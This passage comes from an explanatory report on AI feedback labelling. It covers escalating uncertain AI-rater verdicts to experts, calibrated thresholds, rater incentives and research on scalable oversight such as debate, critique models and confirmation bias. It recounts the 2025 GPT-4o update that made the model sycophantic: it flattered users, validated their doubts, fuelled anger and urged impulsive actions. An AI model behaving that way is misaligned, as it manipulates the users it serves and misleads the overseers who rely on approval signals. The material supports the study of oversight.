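| Pharmacists on everything | $20 | 97.0% |

The 95.6% is the sum of the confident cases that the AI rater gets right (0.7 × 0.95) and the uncertain ones that pharmacists get right (0.3 × 0.97). Sending pharmacists the uncertain cases raises accuracy almost three times as much as sending them random cases, for the same money.

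The confidence threshold for accepting the AI rater's verdict depends on the cost of a mistake. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests this kind of routing with a judge model called JEV, notes that a developer who knew the cost of a wrong verdict could set the threshold by comparing that cost with the cost of escalating. Sending an uncertain case to a pharmacist for $20 cuts the chance of an error from 35% to 3%, so each error avoided costs $62.50. For a confident case, the chance falls only from 5% to 3%, so each error avoided costs $1,000. A developer may well pay $1,000 to avoid rewarding dangerous drug advice, but not to avoid rewarding a slightly wordy answer, so it should set different thresholds for different subjects.

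### When the AI rater is confidently wrong

In the example, routing by confidence leaves 440 wrong labels, 350 of them on cases where the AI rater was confident. Those 350 cases never reach an expert, so even perfect experts would raise accuracy only to 96.5%.

The errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. Suppose the AI rater is confident about 400 of the 1,000 pairs with the persuasive flaw and wrong on 300 of them. The final labels are then right on 98.6% of the other pairs but only 68.2% of the flawed ones. Overall accuracy is still 95.6%, so it doesn't reveal how poor the labels are on the flawed pairs.

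Asking more AI raters may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which a judge model was confident but disagreed with the reference label. The median verdict of three higher-tier language models matched the judge's answer in 82 of them. Some reference labels may be wrong, and only an expert reading the cases could tell. But a developer using such a panel to look for its AI rater's confident errors would have found almost none.

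A subject-matter trigger works better here. If pharmacists judge all 3,000 questions that mention a medicine, as well as the uncertain cases on other subjects, they review about 4,900 cases, which costs roughly $97,000. Accuracy rises to 97% on the flawed pairs and about 98% overall.

This works only if the developer already knows which subject is dangerous. To find out, it can send pharmacists a random 5% of all confident cases. That is 350 cases and costs $7,000. About 17 of them will be errors, and around 15 of those will be reassuring answers about medicines, a pattern a reader should notice.

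### A guarantee for the cases that stay with the AI

Language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with their verdicts, so a developer can't take an AI rater's confidence at face value. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. The developer picks the highest rate of disagreement with people it will tolerate, α, and a small risk δ that the guarantee fails. The method finds a confidence threshold λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

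P(AI rater agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

With α and δ both set at 10%, it works as follows:

1. People label a sample of cases, typically 500, and the AI rater judges the same cases.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the developer counts the cases above it and the disagreements among them.
3. It calculates the highest true disagreement rate that would produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
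4. If that rate is 10% or less, it lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 cases clear one threshold, with 12 disagreements (6%). The calculation in step 3 gives 8.8%, so the threshold passes. Suppose 300 cases clear a lower threshold, with 27 disagreements. The 9% rate looks acceptable, but the calculation gives 11.5%, so the developer keeps the higher threshold.

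To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the model up to five times, each time with example judgements that imitated a different annotator, and averaged the answers. Confidence was low when the answers disagreed. They also chained three models, passing each case from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 until one was confident enough. If none was, the system gave no verdict. They repeated each test 1,000 times with different samples.

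| Task and target agreement | Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, threshold that looked good enough on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Three models with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, threshold that looked good enough on the sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | Three models with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

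The guarantee held about as often as the theory predicts. The chain also tended to withhold verdicts on the pairs that people found harder to agree on. People agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on the pairs without a verdict, compared with 90.2% on the others. The savings depend on how the developer measures confidence. With one imitated annotator and a target of 80%, the chain cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 about every pair. With five imitated annotators and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about each pair.

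The guarantee covers agreement with whoever labelled the sample, and they may be wrong. If lay raters label it, an AI rater that makes the same mistakes about ibuprofen as they do will be approved. Having pharmacists label 500 cases would cost $10,000. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all the cases the AI rater keeps. If a fifth of those cases are about medicines, an AI rater that is wrong on 42% of them and 2% of everything else still meets a 10% target. The developer should therefore calibrate medicine questions separately.

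The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the sample. Jung and colleagues tested answers from chatbots that had not contributed to the sample, and the guarantee still held in over 90% of runs. It could fail more often during training, which pushes the assistant towards whatever answers the raters approve. A developer should draw a new sample as the assistant changes.

### Newer ways to decide or pass

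In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the AI rater each pair of answers in both orders and average its probabilities, so a rater that always favours the first answer counts as unsure. They test a threshold with a running score. For a target error rate of 10%, each correct verdict adds 0.1 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must reach 1. A threshold that lets through 100 verdicts with 9 errors just passes (9.1 − 8.1 = 1).

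It would fail Jung and colleagues' test, because the true rate could be about 14%. SCOPE can be more lenient because it guarantees only that the error rate will stay within the target on average across samples. A developer that draws an unlucky sample could therefore exceed the target. In the main tests at a 10% target, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. The share of pairs that received a verdict varied from 25% to 98%, depending on the judge and the task.

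An uncertain AI rater can also look for evidence before a person takes over. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have the rater try a factual question from memory, search the web if it is unsure, and leave the case for human review if it is still unsure. The error guarantee covers this two-step process for any fixed pair of thresholds. On one set of trivia questions, with a 20% error target, a rater settled about 45% of cases without a search. A search could settle many questions about drug interactions, though the researchers didn't test medical questions. They also didn't carry out the human review.

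*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among several answers. The method first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It names a winner only if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. A pharmacist reviewing an escalated case could then compare two answers instead of five. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) covers which AI judges to consult and when to stop. According to the paper, judges with different names may add nothing new once the others have given their verdicts.

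### Learning which cases people should see

A reward model can help find the labels that most need a person's attention. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label every pair in a dataset, then trained a reward model on the results. Where the reward model disagreed with a label it was trained on, that label conflicted with the general pattern and was probably wrong. The method automatically reversed the labels the reward model disagreed with most and sent the next most suspicious ones for human labelling. It then trained a new reward model on the cleaned data, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process for several rounds.

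On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Labeling the same number of random pairs achieved about a sixteenth of the gain on HH-RLHF. Without the extra weight and the cleaning, five rounds of human labels improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 1.3 on TL;DR.

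The human labels came from the existing datasets, so the experiment does not show how well tired or hurried raters would label a stream of hard cases. The method could also miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the reassuring drug answer, the reward model learns that preference and treats those labels as the most reliable. People check less than 0.1% of the data from that confident region, which would be fewer than ten of the health pairs.

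Routing can also happen during the assistant's training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, measured how far each pair of answers lay from the reward model's training data and sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger model. Sending 24% of pairs raised accuracy on a standard test from 87.3% to 90.6%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 88.2%. They did not send pairs because the two answers were closely matched, since people may really disagree about such pairs and a stronger judge can't remove that disagreement.

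### The GPT-4o update

Developers also need escalation rules for decisions about whole models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

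OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it released the update.

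The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

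The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged. A model that had learned to please users would do well on it. The testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the figures, but OpenAI had no rule that let their doubts override them. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

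OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. Qualitative warnings can now be enough to block one, even when an A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added evaluations for sycophancy and planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback. OpenAI does not say in the post who can block a launch or how strong a tester's doubts must be. The post is also OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment.

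A vague doubt can justify a short pause before a launch, but not cancelling it. The testers could write down the prompts that worried them, and other people could compare the old and new models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. Ten people judging 200 pairs at $2 a judgement would cost $4,000. They should say what is wrong with each reply as well as which is better, because people who only pick their favourite may choose the flattering one.

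### Why warnings stop coming

Raters will stop flagging problems if it costs them money. A rater who could earn $15 an hour loses 75 cents by spending three unpaid minutes describing a danger. The loss is larger if the platform counts the flagged task as unfinished or marks the rater down for being slow.

If flagging a case costs a rater 75 cents, a $5 bonus for each flag that a specialist upholds makes flagging worthwhile only when the rater thinks the flag has more than a 15% chance of being upheld. That threshold is too high for dangerous cases. If a wrong label would do $1,000 of damage, a $20 review is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 2% chance of preventing that damage. The developer can instead pay raters the 75 cents for every flag and talk to those whose flags are almost never upheld. It should not lower raters' quality scores for flags made in good faith.

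Escalated cases can arrive faster than specialists can judge them. Ten pharmacists who each work 30 hours a week and spend 20 minutes on a case can judge 900 cases a week. If 1,000 arrive, the queue grows by 100 every week. The pharmacists may then rush. If their accuracy drops from 97% to 85%, overall accuracy in the routing example falls from 95.6% to 92%, even though the dashboard may show every case judged on time. The developer should put dangerous cases first and leave the least important ones out of training until it can hire more specialists.

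An adjudicating panel can also become a formality. Suppose it has upheld the specialists in all 200 of its cases. If specialists are wrong 3% of the time, a panel that caught every error would have only about a 0.2% chance of upholding 200 decisions in a row. The chance should be even lower in practice, because cases that reach a panel should contain more errors than usual. The panel may be deferring to the specialists, or it may lack the time to disagree. The remedies for deferential auditors also work for panels: hiding the specialist's verdict until the panel has decided, and planting some known mistakes.

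### Precedent and appeals

A ruling should help with the next similar case. For example, the physician's rubric did not cover the earlier question from someone on lisinopril who had been vomiting for two days. A panel of three clinicians, each paid $160 an hour, spends 15 minutes on it and prefers the answer that warns of dehydration and suggests phoning a pharmacist before the next dose. The ruling costs $120. If 40 other pairs raise the same issue, sending each to a specialist instead of applying the ruling would cost $800.

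The panel's record should include its reasons and the facts that mattered, such as the drug and how long the vomiting had lasted. The developer can then:

- add the ruling to the standard, with a version number;
- find the earlier comparisons it affects and relabel them;
- turn the case into a golden question, so that auditors can check whether raters apply the ruling.

Precedent can also spread a mistake. A rater might apply the ruling to a patient who felt sick for an hour, or to a drug that is dangerous to stop. Raters should be free to depart from a ruling if they explain in writing how the new case differs, and specialists should read those explanations. If the drafters later change the clause behind a ruling, the ruling should lapse until the panel confirms it.

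Raters also need a way to contest their own scores. Their appeals help the developer find golden questions with wrong answers, with little extra work. If 20 of 30 pharmacists give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the developer should suspect the answer key first. Someone other than the auditor who gave the score should hear the appeal and explain the decision. If the score was wrong, that person should correct it for everyone the mistake affected, including raters who didn't appeal.

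Each appeal takes a specialist's time, so the developer could charge raters a $5 fee and refund it if they win. Under the earlier pay scheme, a rater who misses the pass mark loses a $47 bonus, so the rater would gain on average by appealing whenever the chance of winning is above about 10%. Low-paid raters might not risk even $5, though, so a few free appeals a month would be fairer.

### Reports from users after release

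Some failures appear only when large numbers of people use the assistant. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting people's reports of experiences with an AI system that they think may have been harmful or wrong, and combining those reports over time to evaluate the system. They argue that individual reports can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, and that combining them makes it easier to decide what to do.

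Suppose users have 100,000 conversations about painkillers and blood-pressure drugs and file 10 reports of dangerous advice. In 2 million other health conversations, they file 40, or 2 per 100,000. If the true rate for the drug conversations were also 2 per 100,000, 10 or more reports would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The developer should send the reported drug conversations to a pharmacist, even though each report might have looked like an isolated complaint.

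The absence of reports is much weaker evidence. A user who likes the reassuring ibuprofen answer has no reason to complain, and someone who is later injured may not connect the injury with the chatbot. Reports can also come in bursts after press coverage or an organised campaign. A workshop abstract with the same main title, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describes two resulting research problems: how to reward useful reports, and how to draw reliable conclusions when reporters are not a random sample. It covers work in progress and does not present a solution to either.

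For the health assistant, one credible report of an injury should go to a specialist within hours, without waiting for a statistical pattern. The reporting form should ask what happened after the user followed the advice, since a thumbs-up can't record that. Pharmacists and doctors should have their own way to report, because they see patients who trusted a wrong answer and never knew it was wrong.

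## Helping raters judge work beyond their expertise

Escalating a case works only if someone at a higher level can judge it. Suppose a doctor asks the health assistant to review the treatment of a patient who takes nine medicines. The assistant writes two long answers that cite dozens of studies, and a pharmacist has 20 minutes to pick the better one. Nine medicines make 36 pairs, so the pharmacist has about 33 seconds to check each pair. Offering a bigger bonus or adding more pharmacists would not correct a mistake about a recent study that none of them has read.

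The developer can instead have an AI system help the rater, which researchers call *rater assistance*. The helper is often similar to the model that wrote the answers, so it may share that model's mistakes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence comes almost entirely from experiments.

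### Four kinds of help

A *critique model* reads a question and an answer and writes comments on possible errors, each attached to a quoted passage. The rater checks the comments, discards the mistaken ones and then judges the answer. On the ibuprofen question, the model might comment that the drug can make lisinopril less effective. A lay rater who wouldn't have thought of the interaction can look it up in a minute.

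Another approach splits the judgement into parts small enough to check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this version:

1. The model states the overall question and divides it into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask several times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence.
3. The rater sees the confident answers as suggestions to edit, and answers the remaining subtasks.
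4. The model combines the answers, or splits an unresolved part further, and the rater reviews the result.

For the patient with nine medicines, each subtask could be to check one pair of drugs, but this would miss a danger that comes from combining more than two. Lisinopril, a diuretic and ibuprofen together are riskier for the kidneys than any two of them, so a pharmacist could approve all three pairs with a note to monitor the patient and still approve a bad plan.

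In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers before a judge, who picks one after the last round. The copies usually write at the same time for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it when one of the debaters points it out, which would make the truth easier to defend than a falsehood.

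The judge can also question a single model, which is called *consultancy*. In most experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model defends whichever answer it chose. Real raters are usually in a situation like open consultancy. A good chatbot's answers are mostly right, which gives people a reason to trust the wrong ones too.

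### An AI that reviews code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested a critique model on real training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to make sure an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, by ordinary RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough.

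CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false alarms. Some contractors received its critique as a draft, which they often cut comments from and less often added to. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing mistaken criticisms, and did little to find bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

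### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

The first encouraging debate results came from reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after questioning a human consultant. With AI debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence than the people did and often repeated themselves. AI consultants were also much worse than human ones at arguing for a wrong answer, which made consultancy look safer.

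In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger debaters and software that marked quotations that matched the story word for word. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training and test phase.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

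In experiments with AI judges, they also varied how persuasive the models were. The judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is a point in favour of debate, because training on human approval tends to make models more persuasive whether or not the developer wants it.

But these judges lacked only information, which the debaters could supply in a form that software could verify. The pharmacist may have every study and still lack the time or statistical knowledge to weigh them. When judges and debaters have the same information, judges have not consistently done better with debate than by answering the question directly, according to a review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

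### Checking that raises confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, questioned whether the gains from assistance come from good judgement at all. They revisited an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a model answered hard questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. Bowman's team thought tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

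Based on the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. On MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern.

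With this strategy, a team can outscore both the person and the model even if the person has no skill at checking the model's answers. Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers. A person who knows 40 and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the team scores 85% (40 + 45), even though the person catches none of the model's mistakes on those 60. If the person knows only 2 of the questions, the team scores 75.5%, barely better than the model alone.

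The transcripts do not prove this account, since a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The account also doesn't explain the gains on the other task in the 2022 experiment, which used long stories that nobody had time to read. Conversation length had no significant relation to accuracy on that task. But the account plausibly explains part of the earlier success, and it suggests that the benefit could vanish on the questions where developers most need help.

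Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half could only chat with the model, and the other half also saw a model-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also saw the arguments 73%. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's 75%, so the arguments may have prevented some of the drop in accuracy seen with chat alone, but they did not make people working with the model more accurate than the model by itself.

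The main experiment gave people far more time. It involved 106 freelancers and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants:

1. gave a first estimate of the probability that each answer was right;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were mostly but not always correct;
3. revised their estimate;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
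5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total and did slightly worse than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

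On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for its answer. The suggested research questions contributed to the misplaced confidence. Experts reviewed the questions for the twelve problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

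Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of this behaviour may have been reasonable. If a search exposes 30% of GPT-4's mistakes and never casts doubt on a correct answer, a rater who finds no problem should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 81%. They will also become more confident in the 70% of wrong answers whose mistakes the search misses. Weak searches may therefore explain the result as much as biased reading does. Either way, a label that a rater has "checked" can deserve little more trust from a developer than the model's own verdict.

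They limit their conclusions to lay judges answering two-choice questions with simple kinds of help, and note that expert judges or longer debates might do better. Their more general challenge is that they knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), recommends testing whether extra time helps or hurts judges who start with the wrong belief.

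### Two results that point the other way

Carro and colleagues tested debate on judges' mistaken beliefs directly. They wrote questions on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and each judge saw one debate. Across five experiments with 507 people, the main results were:

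| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident judges were right more often. Among those at least 75% confident after debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. Debate helped AI judges less reliably, improving GPT-5.2's accuracy but helping few of the others.

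This is good evidence that a debate can correct people's false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy. The debate group started further behind, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 90 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group, and chance could easily produce a final gap of nine points between groups of that size. The experiment also doesn't meet Recchia and colleagues' challenge, because the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% of the questions right with no debate, so a person who simply accepted its answers would have done far better than the judges.

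Google DeepMind found that people and AI together can judge factual accuracy better than either alone, which is called complementarity. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Routing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people evidence that the AI had gathered raised it to 91.3%.

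The second gain may be partly a practice effect. The assisted round was open to people who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues say this could have helped. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Still, both combinations beat simple deference, which would have scored 87.7%.

### Trusting the helper too much or too little

*Over-reliance* means following the AI assistant when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means failing to use it when it is right. Jain and colleagues measured the two separately. For cases where the AI's verdict was correct, they measured under-reliance as the share that assisted raters got wrong. For cases where it was incorrect, they measured over-reliance as the increase in assisted raters' errors compared with unaided raters. Overall accuracy combines the two, so a reduction in one can hide an increase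 in the other.

They compared nine forms of assistance with an unaided group, using different people for each. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the form of help made a large difference:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct, against 71.3% unaided | 64.0% correct, against 61.5% unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% correct | Significantly worse than unaided |
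| Verdict and confidence score | Significantly better than unaided | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Verdict alone | Significantly better than unaided | No significant change |
| One argument for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of AI assistance that significantly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because the AI often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Showing the AI's reasoning without its verdicts did not significantly increase over-reliance, but it did not clearly improve overall accuracy either. The paired arguments, which resembled a one-round debate, were twice as long as the next longest form, and raters may have ignored them.

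The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them significantly less accurate. A developer that keeps its raters for months can't assume that the help that worked in the first week will still work.

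Another possible remedy is to ask raters for a judgement before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But participants in *Confirmation Bias* gave a first estimate before reading GPT-4's answer and still drifted towards its mistakes. Because both groups gave a first estimate, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred even more without it. This step probably does more to protect a pharmacist who has grounds for an opinion than a lay rater who is guessing. It adds little work, and it lets the designer measure how often advice overturns a correct answer.

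### The 2026 trials across many tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance on a much wider range of questions, from expert science to spotting deception. The study focused on 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. People were mostly adopting correct answers that a developer could have taken directly from the model.

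Splitting questions into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual search questions, but did not raise it on three tests of deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The same weakness applies to the kidney example, where no single part contains the problem.

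Shi and colleagues followed with the largest trial so far. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and transcripts that might contain deception. They defined two quantities:

opportunity = P(person right and AI wrong)

risk = P(person wrong and AI right)

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right with probability P(AI right) + opportunity. Any combination of the two can improve on the better source by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk.

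Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and a majority of three unaided people was right on 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk), so perfect selection between their answers would have reached 78.0%. That possible gain is large, and pairing two models offered less because their errors overlapped more.

Assistance reduced the opportunity, the share of items that raters get right and the model gets wrong. Raters who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and without confidence scores, were right on 61.7% of items, almost the same as without help. But their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which cut the opportunity from 12.7% of all items to about 7.1%. Subtasks from Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, so a developer that checked only that figure would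 have considered them a success, but accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Two results help explain the fall. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the correct one only 11% of the time. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The researchers caution that their comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole fall. They also tested rules for deciding whose answer to use, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rater group. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below those from the better source alone.

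These results don't contradict Google DeepMind's. The assistance that worked gave raters sources to read, while the assistance that failed gave them answers to accept. DeepMind's AI also had a well-calibrated confidence score on a single task, whereas Shi and colleagues needed one that worked across eight datasets.

### Testing help before adopting it

A designer needs test cases that are difficult for the assistant but that better-informed experts can settle. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, calls this arrangement a sandwich, with raters below the assistant in skill and expert fact-checkers above it. The experts should have time or information that the raters will lack, such as a full day per case or a patient's later history. Nobody should use these cases to train the assistant or to choose how to present its help.

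Suppose a panel of pharmacists decides which answer is better in each of 400 pairs of health answers. The AI picks the better answer in 320 of them. Three separate groups of lay raters then judge all 400 pairs. One group works unaided, one sees the AI's verdict and reasons, and one sees only quoted evidence.

| Who judges | Right, of the 320 the AI gets right | Right, of the 80 the AI gets wrong | Right overall |
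|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 320 | 0 | 80% |
| Raters alone | 240 | 40 | 70% |
| Raters shown the verdict and reasons | 304 | 12 | 79% |
| Raters shown quoted evidence | 272 | 44 | 79% |

Both kinds of help raise raters' accuracy to 79%, just below the AI's own. If the developer had to use one source for every label, it should use the AI and save money. But raters shown evidence catch 44 of the AI's mistakes, while those shown the verdict catch only 12. The verdict makes raters over-rely on the AI: they mislabel 85% of the pairs it gets wrong, compared with 50% when unaided. Raters shown evidence under-rely on the AI more, mislabeling 15% of the pairs it gets right, compared with 5% for those shown the verdict.

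The developer can use those catches by sending every pair on which the AI and the raters disagree to a pharmacist, who charges $20 and is right 97% of the time:

| Raters' help | Pairs sent to a pharmacist | Pharmacist's fees | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $2,400 | 89.1% |
| Verdict and reasons | 28 | $560 | 82.8% |
| Quoted evidence | 92 | $1,840 | 90.3% |

Raters who see the AI's verdict rarely disagree with it, which makes the process cheap but lets most of the AI's mistakes through. Even unaided raters lead to better final labels than these raters do.

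The test must include enough AI mistakes to measure over-reliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in raters' accuracy on those mistakes from 50% to 40%, each group needs to judge about 385 of them. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, that takes over 1,900 random pairs. Adding extra mistakes to a smaller set means fewer pairs to judge, but raters who notice that the AI is often wrong will trust it less than they would at work.

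The groups should also work under the same conditions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial in which people reviewed legal cases with or without an AI assistant. The two groups sat in separate rooms, with the same files and ten-minute limit per case. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A default like that can make faster raters look better or worse regardless of their judgement, so a designer should record unfinished cases separately.

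The test can also cover raters' reasons. A rater who rejects the reassuring ibuprofen answer because it is too short has picked the right label for a reason that will fail on the next pair. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions to problems in medicine, law, programming and other fields, in which experts have marked or described the errors. A designer can use them to check whether a rater or a critic found the real flaw.

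## What designers cannot know about how raters reason

When a rater chooses between the two ibuprofen answers, the designer sees only the choice. The designer has to guess the values (what the rater wants an answer to do) and beliefs (what the rater thinks is true of the two answers) behind it, along with any mistakes the rater made in reasoning from them to the choice.

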